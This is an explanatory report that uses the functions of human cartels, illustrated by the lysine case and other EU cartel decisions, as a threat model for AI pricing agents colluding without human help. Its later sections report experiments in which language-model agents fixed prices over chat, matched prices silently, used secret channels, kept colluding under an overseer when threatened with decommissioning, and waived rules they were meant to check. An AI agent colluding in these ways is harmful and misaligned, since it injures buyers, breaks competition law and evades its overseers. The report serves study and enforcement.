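# Which Functions of a Human Cartel AI Agents Can Perform Without Human Help

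## What a cartel is and what its members must do

A cartel is a group of competitors who restrict competition together to share the profit a monopolist would earn. Its members usually agree to charge buyers more than each would charge alone, and many cartels also divide up customers, territories or sales volumes. Competition authorities regard this as the most serious offence in their field. The OECD (2025), an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed the jurisdictions that follow its anti-cartel recommendation. All 38 respondents reported that "hard core" cartels are illegal there, even without proof that they affected the market. The term covers arrangements between competitors to fix prices, rig bids, restrict output or share out a market, but not restrictions that reasonably belong to a legitimate joint business.

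*Characterizing Hard Core Cartels Under Article 101 TFEU* (Dunne, 2020) draws four features of a cartel from European Union case law. Competitors coordinate; they coordinate on something basic to competition, such as price, output or the markets each will serve; they do so purely for private profit; and they almost always hide it. Secrecy is a practical necessity, but the definition does not require it. OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting states, works openly, perhaps because its members are sovereign states that EU competition law cannot reach.

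Until recently, people did all of a cartel's work. Tran and Yu (2026) observe in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* that firms are now beginning to let AI agents set prices, bid, negotiate and trade for them. This raises the question of how much of a cartel's work such agents could do without human help.

Economists use "collusion", a broader term than "cartel", for conduct that keeps prices above the competitive level. Collusion is explicit when firms reach their understanding by communicating, and tacit when they keep prices high without communicating because each expects its rivals to answer a price cut with cuts of their own. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, note that tacit collusion need not be collusion in the legal sense. Firms that communicate therefore risk penalties that they might avoid by colluding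 tacitly. Harrington (2006), in *How Do Cartels Operate?*, studied about 20 cartels through the Commission's decisions and found that their members still met frequently and regularly. He inferred that the meetings must have earned them more than tacit collusion would have, since otherwise they would hardly have kept taking the risk.

### Why each member gains by cheating

The competitive price, at the low end of the scale, is the one at which no firm gains by changing its own price alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The cartel price, at the high end, maximises the firms' joint profit and is the price a single owner of all the firms would choose. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) describes a town with two widget merchants who make meager profits. Both would make more money if they raised their prices together, but a merchant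 who did so alone would lose customers to the other.

Unlike the competitive price, the cartel price is unstable because each member can gain by undercutting it. Every sale at the cartel price earns a wide margin, and a small discount attracts many extra customers. The firm that gives the discount keeps the gain, while the other members bear most of the loss. Cheating, or deviation, means undercutting the agreed price or selling more than the agreed share to gain at the other members' expense.

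Cheating can take less obvious forms too. In Harrington's account of the cartel for graphite electrodes, an input in steelmaking, the members agreed to charge 10% more for 28-inch electrodes and 40% more for 30-inch ones than for the standard 24-inch product. One member, Showa Denko, then brought out a 28.75-inch electrode at the 28-inch price. The two market leaders regarded selling a better product at the old price as cheating. They demanded that Showa Denko charge the 30-inch price or stop selling the new electrode, and it stopped selling it.

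### A worked example

Suppose two firms each earn 10 per period while both charge the cartel price. If one undercuts the other, it earns 18 for one period. The other then notices, the cartel collapses, and both earn the competitive profit of 6 in every later period.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit of a firm that keeps to the agreement | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
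| Profit of a firm that cheats in period 1 | 18 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Cheater's total lead so far | +8 | +4 | 0 | −4 |

A cheater is ahead for two periods, level after the third and behind from then on. Whether cheating pays therefore depends on how much the firm cares about later periods. Economists express this as a discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1: a profit of 1 in the next period is worth δ today, a profit of 1 in the period after that is worth δ², and so on. The two courses of action are then worth:

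Keeping to the agreement: 10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10 / (1 − δ)

Cheating: 18 + 6δ + 6δ² + … = 18 + 6δ / (1 − δ)

The firm keeps to the agreement if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives 10 ≥ 18 − 12δ, and so

δ ≥ 8/12 = 2/3.

A firm will cheat unless it values profit in the next period at least two thirds as much as profit now (δ ≥ 2/3). Cheating brings in 8 extra once but costs the firm 4 in every later period, and at δ = 2/3 those later losses are worth exactly 8 today.

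In general, the threshold is the cheater's one-off gain (here 18 − 10) divided by the gap between the cheating profit and the competitive profit (here 18 − 6). Ivaldi and colleagues consider a more extreme case in which two firms with the same costs sell identical goods. Competition drives profit to zero, and a firm that undercuts by a penny takes the whole market, so the threshold is 1/2. With n firms it rises to 1 − 1/n, because each member's share of the cartel profit shrinks while the profit from cheating stays the same. Three firms need a discount factor of at least 2/3, and ten need at least 0.9.

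These thresholds are less demanding than they look. If a firm can borrow freely and faces no risk, its discount factor is 1/(1 + R), where R is the interest rate per period, so a factor of 2/3 corresponds to interest of 50%. If the firm resets its prices every week, impatience alone would break the cartel only if interest rose above 50% a week. Real firms do face risk, and Ivaldi and colleagues point out that the prospect of new competitors weakens a cartel, because a member has less to lose from retaliation if its profits are going to vanish anyway. Even so, firms that meet in the market repeatedly are usually patient enough. It is harder for them to reach 10 each in the first place and to ensure that a cheater gets its 18 only once, both of which the example assumed.

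### The functions of a cartel

Each of those assumptions corresponds to a job that someone must do for a cartel to work, and "function" here means such a job.

The profit of 10 required someone to fix a price and decide how much each firm would sell, and the condition on δ doesn't determine either. In the two-firm case of Ivaldi and colleagues, firms that are patient enough can sustain any price from just above cost up to the monopoly price. Ivaldi and colleagues add that theory offers little guidance on which of these prices an industry will settle on. Reaching agreement means choosing one of the many possible arrangements and getting every member to act on it. The choice usually includes a quota for each member, which is the volume or market share the cartel allots to it.

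The profit of 18 lasted one period because the other firm noticed at once. Monitoring means finding out whether members kept to the agreed price or quota, and the longer it takes to detect cheating, the longer the cheater profits from it.

In the example, the cheater earned 6 in each period after it cheated. Punishment is a response that costs a cheater money, and an arrangement is enforced when the expected response makes cheating unprofitable. One can occur without the other. Suppose both firms have a discount factor of 0.8 and the injured firm reacts only mildly, so the cheater earns 9 in each later period. The cheater is punished, because it earns 1 less per period than it would in the cartel. But cheating still pays, because deterrence now requires a discount factor of at least 8/9. A fall to 6 would have deterred it.

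Ivaldi and colleagues add that once a firm has cheated, retaliating must be in the other firms' own interest. Returning to the competitive price easily meets this requirement, since by definition no firm gains by being the only one to depart from that price. A price war that pushes profits below the competitive level deters cheating more strongly, but it also reduces the profits of the firm that wages it, so that firm needs a long-term reason to go through with it.

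The two firms in the example were also equal. Suppose instead that they split the joint profit of 20 unevenly, 12 to one and 8 to the other, while each could still earn 18 by cheating and 6 under competition. The larger firm now keeps to the agreement at any discount factor above 1/2, but the smaller one needs 5/6. If both have a discount factor of 3/4, the smaller firm leaves and the cartel collapses, though it would have survived with an equal split. A transfer of 1 per period from the larger firm is just enough to keep the smaller one in. This is a side payment, a transfer of money, goods or business between members that makes the arrangement acceptable to each. Harrington found that some real cartels used a type of side payment called a buy-back, in which a member that oversold must buy product from one that undersold.

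Finally, members must keep the arrangement secret and intact. The arithmetic leaves this function out because it includes only two firms and no police. Members have to hide the arrangement from the authorities and customers, deal with suppliers who never joined, and restrain their own staff. The cartels Harrington describes had to handle sales representatives who threatened the agreement by being too eager to sell.

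### AI agents and what "unaided" means

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools, such as a web browser, a messaging service or a payment account. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes agents similarly and lists their four capabilities as perception, planning, memory and execution. The agents that matter here usually run on a large language model, a program that has learned to read and write language from large amounts of text. An agent's owner is the person or firm it acts for. Many of the programs that set prices today are much simpler, as Quanta Magazine notes, and can only adjust prices in response to market data. They may end up charging high prices, but they cannot write to a competitor or propose a side payment.

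An agent performs a function unaided if no human proposes, directs or carries out that function. Humans may still have set the goal and supplied the tools. For example, an owner might tell an agent to maximise profit and give it a chat channel and a wallet, all of which ordinary trading requires. If the agent then uses the channel to suggest a common price to a rival's agent, it has tried to form an agreement unaided, unless the owner told it to find out what the rival would accept.

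In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), for example, researchers offered agents competing in the bluffing game *Liar's Bar* a secret communication channel. Across 31 games, two colluding players who adopted it exchanged 1,869 messages. About 74% of the messages contained an explicit pact not to challenge the partner's plays, and about 80% revealed the sender's own hand. The agents made these pacts themselves, but this is a less clear case of collusion without human help than one with a plain messaging tool would be, because offering players a secret channel hints at a use for it.

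### Four grades of evidence

The evidence on what agents can do ranges from incidents in ordinary use to behaviour that researchers had to spell out in the prompt. This report gives each function of a cartel one of four grades, based on the kind of evidence available for it.

The highest is *seen outside a test scenario*, meaning that agents did it in real use, in a situation nobody had staged to test them. The official record for price cartels is nearly empty. The OECD reported in November 2025 that no competition authority had yet investigated the risk of algorithms engaging in cartel behaviour autonomously, so we can't infer much from the record about how often it happens.

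The next grade down, *done uninstructed in experiments*, means that researchers built the situation and set a goal such as profit but did not ask for the behaviour. Tran and Yu found one case of punishment at this grade. In a simulated market where two firms set prices, they forced one firm to cut its price by 10%, and OpenAI's model GPT-5.2, playing the other firm, matched the cut in full. A firm that cared only about its current profit would have matched little more than a third of it. This grade also includes behaviour that an agent learns from a reward for profit alone, against rivals that learn in the same way.

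*Done only when told or trained to* covers agents that perform a function after a human has described it to them, or after training designed to bring it out. Tran and Yu's experiments with simulated traders belong in this grade. Traders told to punish an aggressive rival did so. Traders without such instructions showed no significant reaction in any of the 24 tests in which they could see each other's orders. This kind of result shows that an agent has the ability, but not whether it would ever use it of its own accord.

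The lowest grade, *not shown*, means that nobody has demonstrated the behaviour. Agents may still be capable of it, and the grade can go out of date quickly because models improve from month to month.

This report does not credit agents with any cartel function on the basis of high prices alone. Tran and Yu trained a small language model against two scripted opponents, one that copied its last price and one that kept cheating, and then had each trained agent play against a copy of itself. Both pairs charged about twice their costs and earned about one and a half times the competitive profit. The researchers then forced one firm in each pair to cut its price by 10%. In the pair trained against the copying opponent, the other firm did not react, and the cut was profitable. In the pair trained against the cheater, the other firm matched the cut, which lost money in four of nine training runs.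 Prices and profits alone would not have revealed that neither firm in the first pair was enforcing the high price.

### Why the missing functions matter

A threat model is an account of what an adversary could do, and by which steps, that security specialists use to decide where to put their defences. The functions of a cartel can serve as a threat model for covert coordination among AI agents. If agents cannot perform a function that their scheme depends on, the scheme either fails or needs a human. Relying on a human weakens the scheme, because people leave traces and can confess. Every jurisdiction in the OECD's survey runs a leniency programme, which grants immunity to the first cartel member that reports the cartel and cooperates, but it is not obvious how such a programme would work against a scheme that only software knows about. The same reasoning applies to collusion that does not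 involve prices. Casper and colleagues cite collusion, alongside miscoordination and conflict, as one of the ways in which systems of several agents fail. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) describes agents that were meant to check each other's work but instead waived a rule that they could not satisfy, a practice the researchers named sticky collusion. The agents went on waiving the rule after the reward for doing so had stopped, even when the researchers told them that it had stopped, so withdrawing the reward was not enough to end the practice. Their memory of earlier dealings helped to keep it going.

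## Which functions real cartels had and which they did without

Cartels work in secret, so economists know them mainly from the cases that authorities have won. Harrington studied European Commission decisions from 2000 to 2004, plus one from December 1999. They cover 23 industries, including vitamins, plasterboard and fine art auctions, and most of the conduct took place in the 1980s and 1990s. He preferred these decisions to American sources because they are 30 to more than 200 pages long, whereas the US Department of Justice usually issued a press release of a page or two. He estimated that he had about two thirds of the relevant cases. He collected facts from them about prices, quotas, monitoring, punishment and meetings, but ran no statistical tests, and he calls his general claims speculative.

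Harrington warns of two biases. Authorities had discovered and successfully prosecuted every cartel in the sample, and these may have been the less effective ones. The account also comes mostly from the prosecuting side, although many cartel members supplied part of it when they confessed under the leniency programme.

Both biases probably affect some functions more than others. A cartel that circulates monthly sales tables leaves much more evidence than one that relies on an understanding and an occasional phone call, so the sample may exaggerate how much organisation a cartel needs. But the Commission only has to prove that competitors expressed a joint intention to restrict competition. It can win a case without finding out whether they compensated each other, so its failure to mention a function is weak evidence that the members did without it.

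### The lysine cartel

Lysine is an amino acid that makes pigs and chickens grow faster. Feed manufacturers buy it almost entirely on price. Until 1991, Ajinomoto and Kyowa of Japan and Sewon of South Korea made all of it. They fixed prices from time to time, and the price reached $3.00 a pound at its highest, according to *United States of America v. Michael D. Andreas and Terrance S. Wilson* (Kanne, 2000), an appeals court's judgment on two executives who later helped run the cartel.

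This early cartel had few functions. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 7 June 2000* (2001) describes a meeting in March 1991 at which the three companies agreed on prices, promised to hold their sales at the previous year's level and set up a "hotline" for reporting violations. The Department of Justice's *Reply Brief for Cross-Appellant United States of America* cites trial testimony that price fixing at the time was "very loose". It attributes the later central sales reports and compensation scheme to a newcomer, the American agricultural processor Archer Daniels Midland (ADM). The department was seeking longer sentences for ADM's executives, so it had reason to stress their role, but the Commission's record of the meetings also shows ADM proposing most of the cartel's mechanisms.

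ADM opened a plant in 1991 that roughly doubled the world's lysine capacity, and another Korean company, Cheil, entered at about the same time. ADM cut its prices to win customers. The average American price fell from $1.32 a pound to $0.68, and ADM's share of world sales rose to about a third. Harrington suspects that ADM was building up the share it wanted as its quota before proposing a cartel.

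In June 1992 ADM, Ajinomoto and Kyowa met in Mexico City. They quickly agreed to raise the price from about $0.70 to $1.05 by October and $1.20 by the end of the year. Dividing up sales was much harder. ADM wanted a third of the market, as much as Ajinomoto, and Ajinomoto doubted that ADM could produce that much. ADM later invited its rivals to inspect the plant. The companies accepted a figure for ADM's 1992 sales but could not agree on a full set of quotas, and they raised the price anyway.

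The price rose to $0.98 in Harrington's account and to $1.05 in Kanne's. By March 1993 it had fallen back to $0.68. Executives testified that without quotas, companies were still tempted to undercut each other, and each had to match its rivals' lower bids or lose sales.

Two details in the Commission's decision complicate this explanation. First, contact with ADM had broken off in November 1992, after the FBI came to the company. The four Asian producers noticed that ADM was offering very low prices and concluded that they could only wait until it got in touch again. They therefore lacked both quotas and a working channel for complaints. Second, the price in Europe was still holding in February 1993, which the producers attributed to Ajinomoto and Sewon limiting their sales there. Sewon had done so under threat of an anti-dumping case (a complaint that an importer sells unfairly cheaply)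 from Ajinomoto's European subsidiary. The European price fell later that spring, but the episode suggests that limits on sales helped to support it.

#### Quotas, scorecards and compensation

Negotiations over quotas took most of 1993. Before a meeting in Vancouver in June, the Asian producers planned to offer ADM 54,000 tonnes and settle at 60,000. ADM insisted on 65,000. In October Michael Andreas of ADM met Kazutoshi Yamada of Ajinomoto in California and threatened to flood the market unless they reached a deal. ADM accepted less than a third of the market in exchange for a large part of future growth in the market.

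The companies worked out the details in Tokyo in December. Ajinomoto received a quota of 84,000 tonnes for 1994, ADM 67,000 and Kyowa 46,000. Sewon received 34,000 or 37,000, depending on whether the Japanese companies would let someone audit their past sales. Cheil stayed away because it wanted a larger quota, but joined in March with 17,000.

At the Tokyo meeting, the cartel also set up a system for monitoring and compensation. Each company would report its monthly sales to Kanji Mimoto of Ajinomoto, who compiled "scorecards" comparing those sales with the quotas. The members would settle any imbalance at the end of the year through buy-backs. Mimoto later testified that once the others guaranteed a company's volume, "lowering the price is very silly".

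Prices stayed at the agreed level in January and February 1994, and Harrington judges that collusion was highly effective from then on. The case is good evidence that an agreement on price alone was unstable in this market. It cannot show how much the quotas alone contributed, because the members adopted quotas, monthly reports and compensation at the same meeting.

Prices also did not follow the arrival of these functions as neatly as Harrington's summary implies. They had already recovered in the summer of 1993, when floods on the Mississippi destroyed much of the American soybean crop and made soybean meal, a substitute for lysine, more expensive. The agreed European price rose from 3.20 marks a kilogram in June to 5.30 in October, before any producer had a quota. After the Tokyo meeting, the agreed price fell to 5.10 marks by May 1994 and 4.25 a year later, though it was still well above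 its June 1993 level. Actual prices were often lower than the agreed ones.

#### Hidden sales and the threat to Sewon

Members began to evade the monitoring almost at once. A memo from January 1994, the month after the Tokyo meeting, shows Ajinomoto keeping 3,500 tons of lysine, about 4% of its quota, away from the cartel's auditors. Cheil later told the Commission that it had always understated its sales. This is weak evidence, because Cheil was trying to show that it had never really joined the quota scheme, but the other members had no way to disprove it. They never agreed on an audit because the Japanese companies wanted each member to use its own accountants, while Sewon wanted one firm to examine them all. At their January 1995 meeting, the members found that 1994 sales had been close to the quotas, but at least two of the five seem to have falsified their figures. Harrington infers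 from the members' satisfaction that they thought the cheating was limited.

In August 1994 Sewon, which was expanding its capacity, caused more trouble by openly demanding 50,000 tonnes for the following year. ADM threatened a price war. At a meeting in Zurich in October, ADM said it would raise its annual sales in Korea, Sewon's home market, from 1,000 tonnes to 5,000, and that it could force the price down to $1.30 a kilogram. Sewon was budgeting for $2.20. Kyowa suggested buying Sewon out.

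Sewon came down only to 46,000 tonnes. Ajinomoto then offered it 40,000 and proposed to buy another 6,000 from Sewon to sell under the Ajinomoto brand, but Sewon refused that too. In January 1995 the other four companies renewed their quotas without Sewon instead of starting the price war. Sewon still agreed to charge the common price and keep reporting its sales, but by April the others were protesting about how much it sold. A cartel could therefore keep operating for a time after a threat had failed and one member had left the quota scheme. It is unknown how much longer this one could have lasted, because the FBI ended it in June.

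#### The informant

The members hid their collusion with fake agendas and a working group they set up in a real trade association. Once, when they met during a poultry exposition, they left the hotel room separately so that customers would not see them together. These precautions did not protect them from a participant who was recording them.

Mark Whitacre, the head of ADM's bioproducts division, was embezzling millions of dollars from the company. To cover this up, he told his superiors in 1992 that Ajinomoto had planted a saboteur in the lysine plant and that someone was offering to sell ADM the saboteur's name. ADM reported the story, and it reached the FBI. When an agent asked to tap Whitacre's phone to record the extortionist's next call, Whitacre realised that no call would come, so he admitted the lie and, to save himself, agreed to help the FBI investigate price fixing. He made between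 120 and 130 tapes for the FBI over the next two and a half years, starting a year before the cartel adopted its quotas and scorecards.

The FBI raided the companies' American offices in June 1995, and the cartel stopped. ADM paid a $70 million fine in the United States for its part, and the European Commission fined the five companies almost €110 million.

### What other cartels left out

The lysine cartel eventually performed every function, but many cartels did not. The table compares nine cartels from Harrington's study, all of which fixed prices. "None" means the members had no such scheme, according to the case record. "Not mentioned" means only that Harrington does not describe one.

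| Cartel and official dates | Sharing the market | Monitoring | Compensation | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lysine, 1990–95 | Full quotas from December 1993 | Monthly sales reports | Buy-backs | Threats of a price war |
| Citric acid, 1991–95 | Quotas | Monthly sales reports | Buy-backs | No price-war threat against members mentioned |
| Vitamins A and E, 1989–99 | Quotas | Monthly sales figures, weekly calls | Buy-backs | Not mentioned |
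| Methionine, 1986–99 | Proposed, apparently never in force | Exchange of sales figures | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Copper plumbing tubes, 1988–2001 | Quotas, some customers | Sales figures a few times a year | None | No formal scheme, but a risk of aggressive pricing |
| Zinc phosphate, 1994–98 | Quotas, some customers | Monthly sales figures | Orders from a large customer | No formal scheme, only pressure at meetings |
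| Sorbates, 1978–96 | Quotas | Comparison of sales twice a year | Buy-backs among the Japanese members, dropped after 1981 | Same buy-backs, dropped after 1981 |
| Fine art auctions, 1993–2000 | No quotas, perhaps some sharing of clients | Exchange of client lists and staff instructions | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Industrial and medical gases, 1993–97 | A truce over customers while prices rose | Reports from sales staff | Not mentioned | Lists of a cheater's customers to target |

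Methionine, another amino acid for animal feed, is a counterexample to lysine. Its makers agreed on target prices and told each other their sales, but apparently never turned those figures into quotas. Part of the evidence comes from a member, Degussa, which said it had proposed a volume agreement that the others never put into effect. Degussa also thought quotas could not have worked because a major producer, Monsanto, stayed outside the cartel. The cartel lasted 13 years by the Commission's dating, but it was not stable throughout. When one member left and Monsanto entered the market in the late 1980s, prices fell by as much as 30%, and the remaining members did not agree on a response until late 1990.

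The makers of sorbates, a group of food preservatives, at first penalized members for exceeding their quotas. In 1981 the Japanese producer Daicel made Chisso, another Japanese producer, buy 60 to 70 tons because Chisso had exceeded its quota the year before. Chisso then asked the group to abolish the penalty system, and it did. The cartel continued for another 15 years. The four Japanese members divided their joint quota in the same proportions from 1979 to 1992, so they avoided the annual bargaining that caused trouble in the lysine cartel.

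The copper tube and zinc phosphate cartels had no written rule about what would follow a violation, and members seem to have managed without one. A maker of copper tubes that bid for another member's customer was phoned immediately and asked to explain, and it knew that the others might respond with aggressive pricing. The makers of zinc phosphate, an anti-corrosion pigment, relied on pressure at meetings. If a member sold too little, the others could let it supply Teknos, the largest customer in the market, for a while. The members' actual shares stayed close to the quotas each year.

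Harrington found some form of compensation in eight of the 23 industries: choline chloride, citric acid, lysine, organic peroxides, sodium gluconate, sorbates, most of the vitamins and zinc phosphate. Eight is a minimum, because a decision can easily fail to mention compensation.

### Evidence from legal cartels

Studying Finnish cartels helps avoid the bias towards cartels that got caught, because cartels were legal in Finland for decades after the Second World War and the authorities kept a register of them. *Anatomy of Cartel Contracts* (Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen, 2019) examines the contracts of 109 manufacturing cartels from this period for 18 types of clause.

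Only a third of the clause types were about raising profits. The rest were meant to keep the cartel together by giving members a reason to comply, organising the cartel and handling outside threats. The cartels raised profits mainly by fixing prices, dividing the market or having each member specialise in different products, and these three methods appeared to be substitutes. Roughly, large cartels agreed on prices, cartels that sold uniform goods divided the market, and small cartels specialised.

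This fits the lysine case, since lysine is a uniform good and its makers could not hold a price until they had divided the market. It also suggests that the combination of price and quota that dominates Harrington's sample is less universal than it looks there. However, the Finnish contracts show only what members planned, not what they did, and they reveal little about concealment because legal cartels had no need to hide.

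### How long cartels last and why they end

How long a cartel lasted is a poor test of which functions were indispensable. Cartels without an indispensable function should collapse sooner, but the official dates cover only the period that an authority could prove. In Harrington's sample, durations range from about two years for soda ash to 29 for organic peroxides, and seven of the 23 cartels lasted ten years or more.

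*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed earlier studies and put the average life of a cartel at about five years, though many break up within a year and some survive for decades. Cheating ended some cartels, but new competitors and the difficulty of adapting the agreement to changed conditions were bigger problems. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2011), a statistical study of international cartels, found that those with a compensation scheme were less likely to break up and those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to. Retaliation may not have caused the breakups, because members retaliate when a cartel is already in trouble.

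A more recent sample adds little about individual functions. Padival and Srinivasan (2019), in *Collusive Strategies in EC Cartel Cases and Implications for Antitrust Compliance Programs*, examined 33 Commission decisions from 2010 to 2018. The median duration in their table is five years. They conclude that larger cartels tend to last longer and that group meetings work better than contacts between pairs of firms, but none of their regression results is statistically significant. They also list the longest-lived cartel, in animal feed phosphates, as having 5 members in one place and 11 in another, an inconsistency that matters in so small a sample. Their most useful finding is that 30 of the 33 cases came to light through a leniency application, so the recorded duration of most of these cartels depends partly on when a member decided to confess.

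The vitamin cartels allow a better comparison because largely the same companies ran them, and for most vitamins they used essentially the same system of annual quotas and regular sales reports. Yet the cartel in vitamins A and E lasted more than nine years, the one in vitamin C less than five and the one in biotin two and a half. Rising Chinese production, which the cartel's high price had encouraged, probably ended the vitamin C cartel. By 1995 the price of vitamin C had fallen by about a third. The members' quotas and monitoring could not stop outsiders from selling more.

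### Which functions a cartel can do without

Nearly every cartel had some kind of agreement and some way of checking that members kept to it. All of Harrington's cartels set common prices, and all but a few also divided the market. Even the methionine makers and the auction houses, which had no quotas, exchanged information about what they were doing. Harrington gives a monitoring schedule for 12 cartels, and in nine of them the members checked on each other at least once a quarter. A group of AI agents without buy-backs or fixed penalties could still resemble a human cartel that lasted for years, but it would be hard to find a precedent for a group whose members could not tell what the others were doing.

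Price and volume agreements can partly replace each other. An executive connected with the copper tubes cartel told an investigator that its members fixed market shares rather than prices because, with volumes allocated, "prices would follow". The way members divide the market also determines how much monitoring they need. Quotas require sales figures from everyone, and members can falsify them. If members divide up customers instead, a firm finds out for itself when one of its customers buys elsewhere. But customers may also notice the arrangement. ADM opposed this method in lysine because it would have been too obvious, and the makers of zinc phosphate took turns supplying Teknos in an irregular order so that it would not become suspicious.

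Frequent monitoring can also reduce the need for compensation. When ADM fell behind its lysine quota, the other producers slowed their sales until it caught up, which left less to settle at the end of the year. Compensation does less to reduce the need for punishment. Harrington points out that a cheater that merely gives back its excess sales has hardly suffered, and suggests that the threat of aggressive pricing made members pay compensation.

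How many of these functions a cartel needs depends on its market. The makers of copper tubes apparently held no meetings in 1995, when a German construction boom had raised demand, and resumed them when the German economy weakened in 1996. In stable industries, cartels could avoid most of the bargaining by freezing market shares at their past levels, as many did. This failed when a member had just built a plant and wanted to run it at full capacity. Sewon withdrew from the lysine quotas for this reason. In choline chloride, another feed additive, the Canadian producer Chinook started up a new plant, refused to accept minimum prices and left the cartel altogether.

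## Three views on what AI agents can do

In some markets, then, a cartel could work with little more than a common price and a way to check on its members. Researchers disagree about whether AI agents can already manage this on their own. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) quotes a senior official at the US Department of Justice who warned of "fully automated cartels operating without any human involvement". Some researchers think agents can organise such a cartel as soon as they can communicate. Others think agents can keep prices high with almost no organisation, which would leave investigators nothing to find. Sceptics reply that most of the reported cases are not cartels, or would not survive in a real market. The views overlap, and some experiments support more than one of them.

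### Agents can already organise a cartel

Some economists doubt that firms can settle on a common price without talking. Ezrachi and Stucke (2020) disagree in *Sustainable and Unchallenged Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, but quote the economists' argument that coordination problems "are hard to solve without communication". If lack of communication is the obstacle, a chat channel removes it for agents that run on language models, because they can easily write to each other.

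Several researchers have let agents message each other without telling them to collude. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by the red team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes sellers that agreed on price floors by the third round. One of them wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate which seller would cover which niche. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* reports that all 13 models tested used an optional chat to form cartels in a simulated auction, and concludes that such models "can coordinate illegally on their own". *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, by Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), found that sellers tried to coordinate more when they could send messages.

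Talking was the dangerous part of running a cartel for people, as the informant's tapes in the lysine case and the many leniency applications in Europe showed. An agent can easily send a message in every round, and it cannot be imprisoned. It also has no reason of its own to apply for leniency, although its owner might do so after discovering what it had done.

Threats of punishment may still affect what agents do. Agrawal and colleagues told some sellers that an overseer was watching and that colluders would lose their trading licences, and these sellers coordinated less. The overseer also limited their messages to five characters once it judged that they were colluding, so the warning alone may not explain the change. But when the prompt also included a message from the chief executive threatening to decommission agents that failed to keep up their margins, the sellers kept their prices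 high despite the overseer. If real agents behave the same way, an owner could cause collusion merely by demanding profit too forcefully.

The lysine case suggests that most of these agents were doing the easier part of a cartel's work, which is agreeing on a price. The lysine producers also did this quickly, but they could not hold the price until they had divided up their sales. Some agents in the simulated auctions went further and took turns winning, which is closer to a quota, but each auction lasted only eight rounds, so the scheme had little time to fail. It is also unclear whether communication raised profits. In the experiments of Agrawal and colleagues, sellers that could send messages asked for higher prices but earned less in total, though profits varied so much that the difference in earnings may have been due to chance. Messages in plain English would also give prosecutors strong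 evidence.

### Agents need very little organisation

Anthropic also ran its pricing game with every direct channel between sellers removed. The sellers matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. Researchers who worry most about silent coordination think this is more dangerous than collusion through messages, which an authority can look for.

Ezrachi and Stucke made the legal and economic argument before firms had language-model agents to set their prices. They expect algorithms to keep prices high without communication in markets that meet three conditions. A few firms must sell similar products at prices their rivals can monitor. A firm that gives a discount must expect its rivals to respond in a way that makes the discount pointless. Customers and outside competitors must be unable to disrupt the arrangement. They stress that most markets do not meet these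 conditions, but they expect software to let firms keep prices high in some borderline markets where they previously could not.

This argument depends largely on speed. In the earlier worked example, a cheater gained 8 because its rival took a whole period to react. If the rival reacts after a tenth of a period, the cheater gains only 0.8 and loses it within another fifth of a period. An agent that checks its rivals' prices every few minutes could match a discount before many customers had noticed it. Its owner would not need monthly sales reports or an agreed penalty.

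They think competition law offers little protection here, because it generally looks for an agreement or at least some contact between competitors. Courts in Europe and the United States accept that firms can arrive at parallel high prices by watching each other, and treat this as lawful unless there is proof that they communicated. Owners could exploit this by programming their algorithms to follow price rises and punish discounts. Algorithms that learn from experience could also find this strategy without their programmers' knowledge, and only in that case would they be colluding without human help. Sethi (2026) disputes that the law is powerless, arguing in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* that the assumptions behind tolerating tacit collusion do not hold for algorithms. Even if Sethi is right, an authority would have to notice the problem before it could act.

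When Ezrachi and Stucke wrote, the algorithms that researchers had studied most were not very practical. Q-learning, for example, finds the most profitable price for each situation by trial and error, which requires long and costly training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, point out that language models arrive already trained. They told their agents to maximise long-run profit and gave them no way to communicate except through prices, yet the agents soon charged well above the competitive level, partly to avoid price wars. The result held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model than the one they started with.

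The records of a firm whose AI agents colluded might contain only an instruction to pursue profit and a list of prices. In *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, Jain and Kiran (2025) argue that no firm will write "collude with competitors" in a prompt, but that a word like "optimize" might have the same effect. Their evidence is slight. In a test of ten rounds per wording, two agents told to produce efficiently divided a market faster than two told to dominate it.

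#### When competitors use the same model

*LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) explains how prices could rise even if no agent reacts to any other. In its mathematical model, two sellers ask the same language model whether to charge a high or a low price, and both follow its advice. The developer later retrains the language model on the results, so that it recommends whichever price earned more.

Suppose each seller earns 3 if both charge the high price and 2 if both charge the low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 3.5 and the other earns 1.5. Sellers choosing independently would always do better with the low price, earning 3.5 instead of 3 if the other charged the high price and 2 instead of 1.5 if the other charged the low one. But if the model gives both sellers the same advice every time, neither undercuts the other. The training data then contain only profits of 3 from high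 prices and 2 from low ones, so retraining makes the model recommend high prices more often.

The advice does not have to be identical every time. Suppose the model recommends each price half the time, and the two sellers receive the same recommendation with probability *q*. A seller that charges the high price then earns 3*q* + 1.5(1 − *q*) on average, and one that charges the low price earns 2*q* + 3.5(1 − *q*). The high price earns more when *q* is above 2/3.

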